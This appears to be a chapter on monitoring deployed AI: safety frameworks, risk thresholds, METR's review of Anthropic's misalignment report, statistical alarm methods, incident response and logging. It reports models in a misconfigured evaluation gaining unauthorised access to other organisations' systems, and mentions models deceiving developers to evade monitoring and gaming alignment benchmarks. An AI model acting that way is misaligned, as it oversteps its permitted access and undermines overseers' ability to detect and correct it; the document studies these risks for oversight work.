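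A control indicator that measures only a classifier's performance on a test set would miss both problems. In the hospital example, a classifier that stops 99% of the attempts it checks, but checks only 90% of the traffic, stops 89% overall. About 109 attempts a year would get past it instead of ten, and expected deaths would rise from 0.5 to more than five. The laboratory therefore needs a second control indicator for coverage. Each day, it could send harmless messages designed to trigger the classifier through each of its products. If the classifier didn't respond in one of them, the laboratory would know it had stopped working there.

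### What safety frameworks commit companies to

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. SaferAI's assessors scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

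The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The assessors also calculated that a company adopting all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54% overall.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

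Risk thresholds and indicators are in the last row, which has the lowest score even for the best practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, like the benefits office's first requirement that "answers should be accurate". The assessors suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that are not yet fully developed.

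Many commitments were also optional, and an if-then rule has little force if the company can choose not to act when the condition is met. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often left unclear who had the final decision.

The assessors discuss the scores' limits. The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and the company may not follow it. Another assessor might have scored some frameworks differently. The benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's August report describes thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that are more recent than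 the assessment. The finding about vague thresholds is the most robust, since anyone can check the wording.

Governments have started to rely on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although the assessors note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the AI Office.

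The Code applies to models, unlike Article 72, which covers high-risk systems. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to keep monitoring a model after release and to gather information on its capabilities, tendencies and effects. They use this to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs updating. The Code suggests sources such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories must also give independent evaluators adequate free access to their models. They must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, but they choose the values themselves, so the Code sets no limit on acceptable harm. Its requirements still go beyond what most of the frameworks contained in 2025.

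### Whether thresholds should be numbers

A company that states no risk tolerance still accepts some risk, because its safeguards stop some attempts and let others through. SaferAI's assessors argue that outsiders can't properly scrutinise a tolerance that is only implied by the choice of safeguards, and that an explicit tolerance makes it obvious when a company later weakens it.

Verbal risk ratings don't show how much a risk has changed. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned autonomous actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated a similar danger "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The last change was clearly upward, but the risk could have doubled or grown tenfold.

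Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. According to the August report, severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these terms to mean 1% and 70% would calculate a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55% would calculate 4.5%, which is 15 times as high. A company can avoid this problem by defining each term as a range of probabilities, though it is then using numbers rather than words alone.

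A fixed number would also prevent safety from declining across the industry. SaferAI's assessors found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. As with the benefits assistant's relative limit, every company could then meet its own standard while all of them became less safe.

The main argument against numerical thresholds is that nobody knows how to measure the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken human control or take over. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra adds that it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months. A company's promise to keep the yearly chance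 of losing control below one in 10,000 would be misleadingly precise, because no available data could show whether the company had kept it.

A threshold can also become outdated. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus partly to the speed of technological change. A threshold of 20% on a set of exercises is of little use once every new model solves all the exercises.

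Companies have their own reasons to avoid precise thresholds. A number would make a violation easier to prove, so a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage them to write vague ones. Companies also want room to change course. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange about the third version of Anthropic's safety framework. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may be necessary, but it makes the company's decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

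The argument from measurement is strong for risk thresholds but weak for control indicators. A few hundred tests can refute the claim that safeguards stop 99% of test attempts, so a company has little excuse for not stating a figure. A condition for capabilities can be clear without a percentage. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure may cause loss of life. A laboratory could similarly commit to act once a model completes any one of five named exercises unaided. For expected harm, it could publish a range and the estimates behind it. Others could then dispute the figure of 1,000 attempts a year or the 1 in 1,000 chance of success, which they couldn't do if the laboratory said only that the risk was "low".

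Some researchers hope to estimate expected harm continuously. Banerjee and Raju propose a statistical model that observes how a system interacts with its surroundings, infers the risks arising from its data, hardware and software, and compares each with its own "risk budget". They prove that the method keeps risk within budget under stated assumptions. But it does not observe harm directly, and somebody still has to specify how bad each outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable, which is the difficult part for a catastrophe that has never happened.

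### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can test whether a company's evidence supports its rating. Anthropic's 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. Four of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.

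On 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

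The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

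The doubt about detection matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also returns "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%. If it returned "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same result would reduce the estimate to about 1.2%. METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, when its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was over the sensitivity of the company's alignment assessment.

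METR's agreement rests on the models' limited capabilities, so it has to be checked again for each more capable model, whereas reassurance based on good safeguards might carry over. Anthropic describes the stronger of its two unreleased models as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, and METR already could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities in its own tests.

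METR has reached similarly divided verdicts on the risk that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

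Anthropic's threshold for concern was a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to accelerate it. In August, Anthropic judged that this had not happened, but it was less confident than before, partly because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in November after getting much deeper access to the company's data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

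That disagreement shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Measuring "a doubling" requires knowing how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe. The company and its reviewers can therefore look at much of the same data and disagree about whether the models have crossed the threshold. An early-warning threshold should lead to action while the answer is still uncertain, so Anthropic would do better to treat the threshold as crossed when it plausibly has been.

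Many assessments also come too late, because they take place when a model is released to the public. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. In August, for example, Anthropic's staff were using its strongest unreleased model.

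### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases and explains how the company found them.

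Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. One of those transcripts showed that an early Opus 4.6 model had caused a fourth incident in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this incident on 9 September.

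The fourth incident thus went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic disclosed it within six weeks of finding it. Faster detection would have made much more difference than faster disclosure. The transcript existed from the start, but people had little reason to look at it because they believed the evaluation was cut off from the internet. Staff could have tested that belief with a simple control indicator by checking before each evaluation whether the test environment could reach an outside address, with a threshold of zero successful connections.

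After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is useful evidence that there were no more, but it doesn't establish it. A search that finds four out of four known cases could still have a sensitivity as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The people who designed this search already knew what those four cases looked like, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models' work may fail to notice some of the same problems they do.

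Searching more transcripts can also make incidents look misleadingly rare. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, while the three in the original scan amount to one in 47,000. The original scan's rate is the better guide to how often models behave this way when they have the opportunity, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Neither rate includes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

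The January incident happened before Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February, but nobody at the company knew about it. If three similar incidents were enough to raise the rating in August, knowing about this one might have raised it half a year earlier, or at least prompted a check of the other evaluations then.

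## Deciding when a measurement should raise an alarm

An office that grades a sample of answers every week has to decide beforehand how many errors should set off an alarm, because the sample's error rate can differ from the true rate by chance. Suppose caseworkers grade 800 of the 700,000 answers the benefits assistant gave in a week and find 13 wrong, which is 1.6%. The true error rate for that week might be 1%, or it might be 2.5%, well over the office's 2% ceiling.

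### False alarms, missed breaches and delay

A false alarm goes off while the system still meets its condition. A missed breach is one that sets off no alarm. Detection delay is the time between the start of a breach and the alarm. After a missed breach, the delay continues until a later measurement or a complaint reveals the problem.

With a fixed number of graded answers, the office can reduce false alarms only by missing more breaches. The table shows the trade-off for 800 answers.

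| Alarm goes off at | False alarms if the true rate is 1% | Missed breaches if the true rate is just over 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 errors or more | 18% | 8% |
| 13 errors or more | 6% | 19% |
| 15 errors or more | 2% | 37% |

The middle row comes close to a common convention in statistics, which accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change. The number of answers required is roughly

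*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²,

where *p* is the normal error rate and *q* the rate to detect. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 800 answers, or 27 hours of grading at two minutes each. The office needs another 800 for every language it wants to test separately, even if few people use that language. If the assistant gives only 50 answers a week in a language, collecting 800 takes 16 weeks.

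Large faults take far fewer graded answers to detect. To tell a 10% error rate from a 1% rate, caseworkers could grade 30 answers and raise an alarm if they find two or more errors. That rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and catches the fault about 82% of the time.

An alarm at 13 errors in 800 is a warning that the error rate is no longer 1%. If the true rate were 1.5%, which the office accepts, the alarm would still go off 42% of the time. For good evidence that the rate is above 2%, the office would need 24 errors, but it would then miss a true rate of 3% almost half the time. It could use both thresholds, doing more grading at 13 errors and taking action against the assistant at 24.

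Some of the delay comes from the schedule for sampling and grading rather than from statistics. If caseworkers draw their sample on Mondays and take three days to grade it, a fault that starts on a Tuesday can't set off an alarm until Thursday of the following week. The outdated income limit caused about 4,000 extra wrong answers a day, so a nine-day delay would add about 36,000 wrong answers. If the office waited for the agency's decisions instead of grading answers itself, the delay would be eight weeks longer.

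### Why daily tests produce so many false alarms

An office that wants a shorter delay may test every day. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the office should expect about 18 false alarms.

Rechecking data as it accumulates can also cause too many false alarms. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% chance of error. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But when they recalculated it as up to 1,000 observations arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

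The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the tests. With 30 tests and a total of 5%, each test gets 0.17%, and the office would have to grade about 1,700 answers a day to keep the same chance of catching a 2% error rate. An equal division also requires knowing the number of tests in advance. For monitoring with no end date, the office could give each test a smaller share than the one before, for example in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first test would get 3% and the thirtieth only 0.003%, so later tests would raise an alarm only on very strong evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that a bound designed for continuous checking was tighter than ordinary bounds corrected in this way at every sample size they considered.

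Testing many things at once also produces more false alarms. If the office tests four kinds of error in five languages and ten groups of claimants, it runs 200 tests a week and should expect ten false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With a limit of 10%, about one alarm in ten may be false, which is acceptable if staff have time to investigate all ten.

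### Sequential risk monitoring step by step

Podkopaev and Ramdas published a method in 2022 that lets staff check as often as they like. It compares the error rate after launch with a baseline, and it works as follows:

1. Grade a sample from a period when the system worked acceptably, and calculate an upper bound on the baseline error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in the error rate that the office is willing to accept.
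3. After launch, keep a running average of the error rate on all graded answers so far. After each new answer or batch, calculate a lower bound on the true running average. This bound has to be valid at every moment, not just at one planned check.
4. Raise an alarm the first time the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 baseline answers were wrong, and the upper bound on the baseline error rate is 1.8%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the current error rate passes 2.3%. A running average of 3% with a margin of one point (a lower bound of 2%) would not trigger it, but 4% with a margin of 1.5 points (a lower bound of 2.5%) would.

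The choice of bound makes a big difference. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/*a*) / (2*n*)) to the measured rate, where *a* is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong and *n* is the number of answers. For 1,000 answers and a 2.5% chance, it adds 4.3 points, giving an upper bound of 5.3%, which is far too high to show that the rate is below a 2% ceiling. The 1.8% comes from an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that bounds that adapt to the variation in the data were much tighter than Hoeffding's and raised alarms sooner.

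A gambling game shows how a bound can stay valid at every moment. The office starts with an imaginary £1. Every wrong answer triples the money and every correct answer reduces it by about 4%. The game is fair if 2% of answers are wrong, and a losing one if fewer are. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however long the game lasts and however often anyone looks at the balance. If the office raises an alarm at £20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. If the true error rate were 6%, the balance would reach £20 after roughly 120 graded answers on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds based on betting when the error rate is constant, and another kind when it may drift.

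If the true running average never exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the office chooses. A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so the office divides that level between them. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The method makes no assumption about the kind of drift, but the loss on each answer must have a fixed range, such as 0 for correct and 1 for wrong. The grades must be right, and the graded answers must be independent and represent what the system is doing at the time. If the office graded only the answers given to people who later applied for the benefit, its sample would miss wrong refusals and the guarantee would apply to the wrong error rate. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed breaches or delay, so a monitor that never raised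 an alarm would satisfy it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the lower bound can be compared with a fixed limit instead of a baseline, so the alarm would go off when the bound passes the office's 2% ceiling.

### What the experiments found

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on images altered in ways that a deployed model might encounter. A network trained to read handwritten digits from clean images received altered ones in batches of 50, and the monitor tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the error rate that much, although this alteration looks the mildest to a person. In another test using photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. These results support the claim that the method can ignore harmless changes, but the experimenters could label every image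 instantly.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a method for cases where true answers are scarce. The method keeps the same alarm rule but calculates the running average with the prediction-powered estimate, which combines a few true answers with many guessed ones. In the experiments, the monitor received one case with a true answer and 15 without at each time step.

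In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs. The true running average passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the 2022 method, which used only the true answers, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true answers after launch never raised an alarm. In another version, which used the monitored model's own confidence instead of a separate model's guesses, the alarm came at about step 760 rather than 790.

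The second experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. The researchers mixed in harder questions from step 200, and the running average passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the old one at about step 530. The guesses shortened the delay from 250 steps to 220, a 12% reduction, compared with 20% in the image experiment. Each step used one true answer, so the office would save 30 or 40 human grades, a little over an hour's work.

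The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in these experiments. An office that allowed only 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. In a separate check with a 15% limit, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the limit throughout.

Guesses can also delay an alarm. The combined estimate can fall below zero or rise above one, so the method has to rescale it before calculating the bound, which loses some sensitivity. The guesses help only if they reduce the variation enough to offset this loss. The researchers therefore weight the guesses by how well they have matched the true answers so far. With Qwen2-VL-7B supplying the guesses, this moved the average alarm from step 519 to step 498. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the improvement was only 11 steps.

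### Stopping a single bad answer

A monitor can also raise an alarm about a single answer while the model is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of alarm. A second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output so far is safe or correct, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate drops below a threshold.

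To set the threshold, the team uses conversations that people or a model have already labelled. In its simpler version, the threshold is the highest value for which

(number of safe conversations wrongly flagged + 1) / (number of safe conversations + 1)

is no more than the permitted false-alarm rate. With 199 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. A stricter version allows for the chance that the labelled conversations were unusually easy.

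Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by a Mistral model, which got 26% right. On average, the simple monitors flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. More complex monitors from earlier work caught more wrong solutions, but much later. The comparison of delays is slightly unfair because the average includes only the solutions that a monitor caught, so a monitor can look faster just because it misses the hardest cases.

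The quality of the verifier mattered more than the alarm rule. On one set of harmful exchanges, monitors using a verifier trained for that purpose caught nearly all the unsafe ones. On another set, with a general-purpose safety model as the verifier, they caught fewer than 80%. For mathematics, the verifier was also replaced with the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught then fell from over 90% to about 50%.

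Here the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each answer, so the benefits office's monitor would interrupt thousands of correct answers a day. The guarantee also assumes that new conversations resemble the labelled ones, so it could fail after the kind of change sequential risk monitoring is designed to detect. The office could use both methods, this one to stop individual answers and sequential risk monitoring to watch the error rate.

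### A good record can hide a new breach

Suppose the assistant's error rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%. After *d* more days, the average since launch is (100 × 1% + *d* × 10%) / (100 + *d*), which first exceeds 2% on day 13. In those 13 days, the assistant gives 130,000 wrong answers. The early low-error days pull the average down, so this delay occurs even if caseworkers grade every answer perfectly. If the jump came after a full year at 1%, the average would take 46 days to exceed 2%.

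A seven-day average reacts much faster.

| Error rate after 100 days at 1% | Average since launch exceeds 2% | Seven-day average exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Day 101 | Day 4 |
| 10% | Day 13 | Day 1 |

The question-answering experiment shows the same effect. The questions became harder at step 200, but the running average took another 80 steps to pass the limit, and the reported delay is counted only from that point. The researchers write that they aim to detect lasting degradation, while other methods look for violations at a particular moment. The office's condition applies to "any week", so a monitor based on the average since launch would test a different condition.

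An estimate from a recent window is less precise because it uses fewer answers. If caseworkers grade 100 answers a day, a seven-day window contains 700, compared with more than 10,000 since launch. Repeatedly testing new windows also brings back the problem of too many false alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new sequential test at each time point while the old ones continue. In the gambling game, after 100 good days the original £1 has shrunk to practically nothing, and no realistic run of errors would raise it to £20 soon. A new £1 staked each morning is unaffected by those earlier losses. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the new £1 reaches £20 after about 45 graded answers, which is less than a day's work.

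The guarantee is weaker, however, because new tests start every day and one will probably raise a false alarm eventually. The office can control only how often false alarms happen. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 days. To raise that to a year, the office would set the alarm at £365 instead of £20. A 10% error rate would still set off the alarm after roughly 85 graded answers. Dolin and colleagues cite a study of medical AI that used a related tool, the CUSUM chart, to track changes in inputs. In the gambling game, a CUSUM chart would correspond to topping the balance back up to £1 whenever it falls below that.

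### Breach, compliance and unknown

A week without an alarm doesn't prove that the assistant stayed below its ceiling. If caseworkers grade 100 answers and find no errors, the true rate could still be 3%. The office should therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound and choose among three verdicts:

- Breach, if the lower bound is above the ceiling.
- Compliance, if the upper bound is below the ceiling.
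- Unknown, if the ceiling lies between the two bounds.

The table applies these verdicts to single weekly samples, with 95% confidence intervals and the 2% ceiling.

| Graded answers | Wrong | Plausible true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% | Unknown |
| 800 | 7 | 0.4% to 1.8% | Compliance |
| 800 | 12 | 0.8% to 2.6% | Unknown |
| 800 | 30 | 2.5% to 5.3% | Breach |

"Unknown" will be a common result. If the true rate stays at 1% and caseworkers grade 800 answers a week, the result will be unknown in about four weeks out of ten. With 1,300 answers, it would be unknown in about two weeks out of ten. If the office updates the bounds continuously instead of weekly, it needs wider bounds that remain valid at every moment.

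Published methods differ in what they conclude when a test raises no alarm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, the absence of an alarm means only that testing continues. Under Dolin and colleagues' decision rule as written, staff accept the hypothesis of no excessive decline whenever the test fails to reject it. This is common shorthand in statistics, but a hospital that followed it literally could "accept" that a model was working after checking only 20 patients.

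The office also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A rule that acts only on a proven breach favours the supplier, because poor measurement makes a breach harder to prove. The office could instead require a verdict of compliance before it extends the assistant to a new language or pays a bonus. For routine operation, it could accept one week with an unknown verdict, then require more grading. The verdict for a language with very few users may remain unknown for months, and the office would have to decide whether the possible harm is low enough to keep the service open.

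### From the alarm to a response

Rao and colleagues identify the lack of guidance on reporting and responding to incidents as one of the gaps in monitoring. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

After an alarm, staff first triage it by checking whether it is genuine and how serious the problem is. For the benefits assistant, a second caseworker could regrade the answers marked wrong. Someone should also check that the sample was random and that the rubric or the automated judge hasn't changed. If the errors are real, staff look for what they have in common, such as a language, a topic or a starting date.

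Triage takes time, and people who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore them. As with misuse flags, most alarms will be false if real breaches are rare, but a second check can remove most of the false ones. For the office, that check would be a second graded sample of the same size. If each sample catches 80% of breaches, requiring both to show a breach lowers the share caught to 64% and adds several days. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats the balance between sensitivity and alert fatigue as unsolved.

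Whether to act before confirming the alarm depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If 20% of the 2,000 daily answers in Polish appear wrong, leaving Polish answers on for another day may misinform 400 people. Switching them off for a day sends 2,000 people to the telephone line, which is inconvenient but easy to reverse. The office would probably do better to switch them off and then grade a second sample.

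A rollback restores the previous version of the system. It is usually the quickest remedy when the errors began with a new release, as long as the supplier has kept the old version working. It would not have fixed the outdated income limit, because the previous version used the same document. In that case the office needs a restriction, such as sending all questions about income to caseworkers until someone corrects the document.

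Notification starts with the people who were harmed. A claimant who was wrongly refused in April may lose money every month until someone tells her. The supplier may also have to warn other offices that use the same system.

The office can write these decisions down before the first alarm. A plan for the benefits assistant might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Who is responsible | Deadline |
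|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown for two weeks running | Grade another 800 answers | Head caseworker | End of the following week |
| Breach in one language | Switch off eligibility answers in that language | Service manager | Next working day |
| Breach soon after a new release | Restore the previous version, then grade a new sample | Supplier | Four hours |
| Claimants relied on wrong answers | Contact them and reopen their claims | Head of benefits | Begin within a week |

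The plan should also apply to problems that people report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If an advice centre calls to report three identical wrong refusals, staff should investigate as they would after an alarm from the weekly sample.

After a repair, the office has to start a new sequential test, because the old running average still includes the bad period and could stay above the ceiling for weeks after the repair has worked. The office should lift the restriction only after a fresh sample shows compliance, since the absence of a new alarm would leave the verdict unknown.

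### When developers must tell the authorities

Some incidents also trigger a legal reporting deadline. The rules in California and New York apply to developers of the most capable models, while Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents with high-risk systems.

| Law | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
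| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

The Californian deadlines appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Developers send the 15-day reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its portal also accepts reports from the public and is described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers send a 24-hour warning to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. They may amend a report later, so they don't need to know the cause before they file. The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

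*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* is the source for the EU deadlines. Article 73 follows the same timetable as Article 72, which is in the same chapter.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) or from loss of control of the model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the final version of New York's law uses the same definition,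 so a developer could have to report the same event to New York within three days and to California within 15.

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. If monitoring takes seven months to find one, a report 15 days later still meets the deadline. A developer with poor monitoring will therefore have fewer incidents to report and more time before it has to report them. A law could reduce this advantage by also requiring developers to state when each incident began, which would at least show how long detection took.

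None of the American deadlines would apply to the benefits assistant's outdated income limit. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might cover some wrongful refusals, depending on the case. Most of the claimants the assistant misinformed would have to rely on the deadline in the office's own plan.

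## What must be recorded, and who can see it

The office plans to contact claimants who relied on wrong answers, but it can do this only if it knows which answers were wrong and who received them. Ordinary telemetry, the data that a running system automatically sends to its operators, doesn't contain this information. For a chatbot, it consists mainly of timings, status codes and token counts for each question and answer, which are enough to monitor the service's health and calculate the bill.

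### One answer and its record

On 3 April, two days after the agency lowered its income limit, a claimant asks the benefits assistant in Polish whether she qualifies. Her income is between the new limit and the old one. The assistant finds the outdated document and tells her she qualifies. The table shows a record that would let the office check for breaches of its 2% ceiling and look for their causes.

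| Field | Entry for this answer | What the office can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary telemetry | 3 April, 10:42; 1.8 seconds; success; 900 tokens in, 150 out | Monitor the service, or assign the answer to a week |
| Question and answer | Her question; "Yes, you qualify" | Grade the answer |
| User group | Polish speaker | Test the ceiling for each language |
| Model and prompt versions | Model 7, instructions 12 | See whether errors began with a new version |
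| Retrieved document | Income rules, text of 10 January | Trace the error to the old limit |
| Tool actions | None | Check what an agent did as well as what it wrote |
| Grade | Materially wrong; caseworker 4, rubric 3 | Count the error, or check the grader |
| Later outcome | Agency refuses the claim on 29 May | Compare the grade with the agency's decision |

If the question and answer are missing, nobody can grade what the claimant read, so the office can't test the ceiling in any language. A missing language entry is less serious, because staff can work out the language from the text. Without the model version or the document, the office can still measure the error rate but will struggle to explain it.

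If an automated judge graded each answer immediately and the office kept the grade but deleted the text, caseworkers couldn't check the judge's work, and the office couldn't regrade old answers if it later found a mistake in its rubric.

The date matters for grading too. The same answer would have been correct on 31 March, so caseworkers have to apply the rules for the day the claimant read it.

The office also needs a dated list of changes to the system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends logging model updates, further training, deployment approvals, and changes to safety filters and to the tools a system may use. If errors begin on 12 May, staff can look up what changed that day.

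### Traces and evaluation pipelines

Engineers can collect such records by tracing. A trace follows one request through the system and consists of spans, each recording a single timed step. The Polish question might produce a span of 0.2 seconds for the search of the agency's documents and another of 1.5 seconds for the call to the model. Engineers use these timings to find slow steps, but a span can also hold the identifier of a document or the text of an answer. An agent that fills in forms would add a span for each tool it used.

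Tracing systems often keep only some traces to save space. If the office keeps only slow or failed requests, it will lose the answer of 3 April, which was quick and recorded by the server as a success. The office needs to keep a random sample of all requests.

An evaluation pipeline is a program that takes answers from the records, sends them to a judge or to caseworkers for grading, and attaches each grade to the right answer. Each answer therefore needs an identifier that stays with it from the start. The office must also be able to match that identifier to the agency's decision, which arrives eight weeks later from a different database.

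### What OpenTelemetry standardises

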